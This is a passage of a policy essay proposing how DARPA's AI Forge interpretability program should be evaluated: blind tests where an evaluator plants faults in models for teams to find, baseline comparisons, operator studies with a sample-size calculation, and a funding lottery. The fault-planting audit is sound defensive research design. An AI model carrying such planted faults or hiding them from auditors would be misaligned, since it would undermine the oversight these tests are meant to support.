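If DARPA wants to justify AI Forge by adoption, it should first find out whether opacity is the obstacle. It could ask the fifteen or more agencies from its workshop to list systems that met their performance requirements but still went unused, and to give the reason for each. This would cost very little compared with $40 million. If the lists are short, or most of the reasons given are cost and security rules, DARPA should fund the research for safety or science and drop the claim about adoption.

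Every team working on the same kind of problem should face the same test, as DARPA first planned for the XAI program. An independent evaluator could plant faults in models and have each team look for them without being told what they are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that works with DARPA and NSF on the program, already evaluates AI models and would be a natural choice. The evaluator should also try the simplest alternatives on the same models, including linear probes and asking the model directly. An agency has no reason to install a method that can't beat these alternatives, though the method may still be scientifically interesting.

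A team that claims to help operators should have to show it on operators, with some wrong advice in the test. Suppose people reject 40 percent of wrong advice without an explanation, and a project hopes to raise this to 50 percent. For the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the number of wrong-advice decisions in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.4(0.6)+0.5(0.5)\big]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

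If each person judges 20 cases and the advice is wrong in 5 of them, the study needs about 77 people per group. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A $1.5 million project could afford this, although recruiting 150 intelligence analysts for an afternoon might be harder than paying them. Projects that only build tools for testers should measure how many faults testers find, and don't need to study operators.

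Teams that promise to find internal causes should have written permission to inspect and change a model's internals before their 12 months begin. Otherwise they could spend much of the year negotiating access, or end up studying only what the cloud service exposes.

DARPA should also set aside money for whoever takes over the results. The Pentagon's AI office committed an amount equal to about 8 percent of XAI's early budgets to XAITK and another toolkit. The same share of AI Forge's $40 million would be $3.2 million, enough to maintain perhaps one or two tools. Open-source licences let anybody take over the software, but someone still has to pay an engineer to fix it when the next model uses a different format.

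AI Forge could produce much better evidence of its effect than XAI did. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, so DARPA will have a ranked list with a clear cutoff for funding. It could choose by lottery among the proposals near the cutoff, then track the research, software and users of both the funded and unfunded groups for five years. With only several awards a year, the comparison would take a few rounds to become informative. The Pentagon is already developing outcome measures for its own laboratories and affiliated research centres because counts of activity and spending don't measure results, according to the release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. It could develop similar measures for the universities in AI Forge before the first projects finish.
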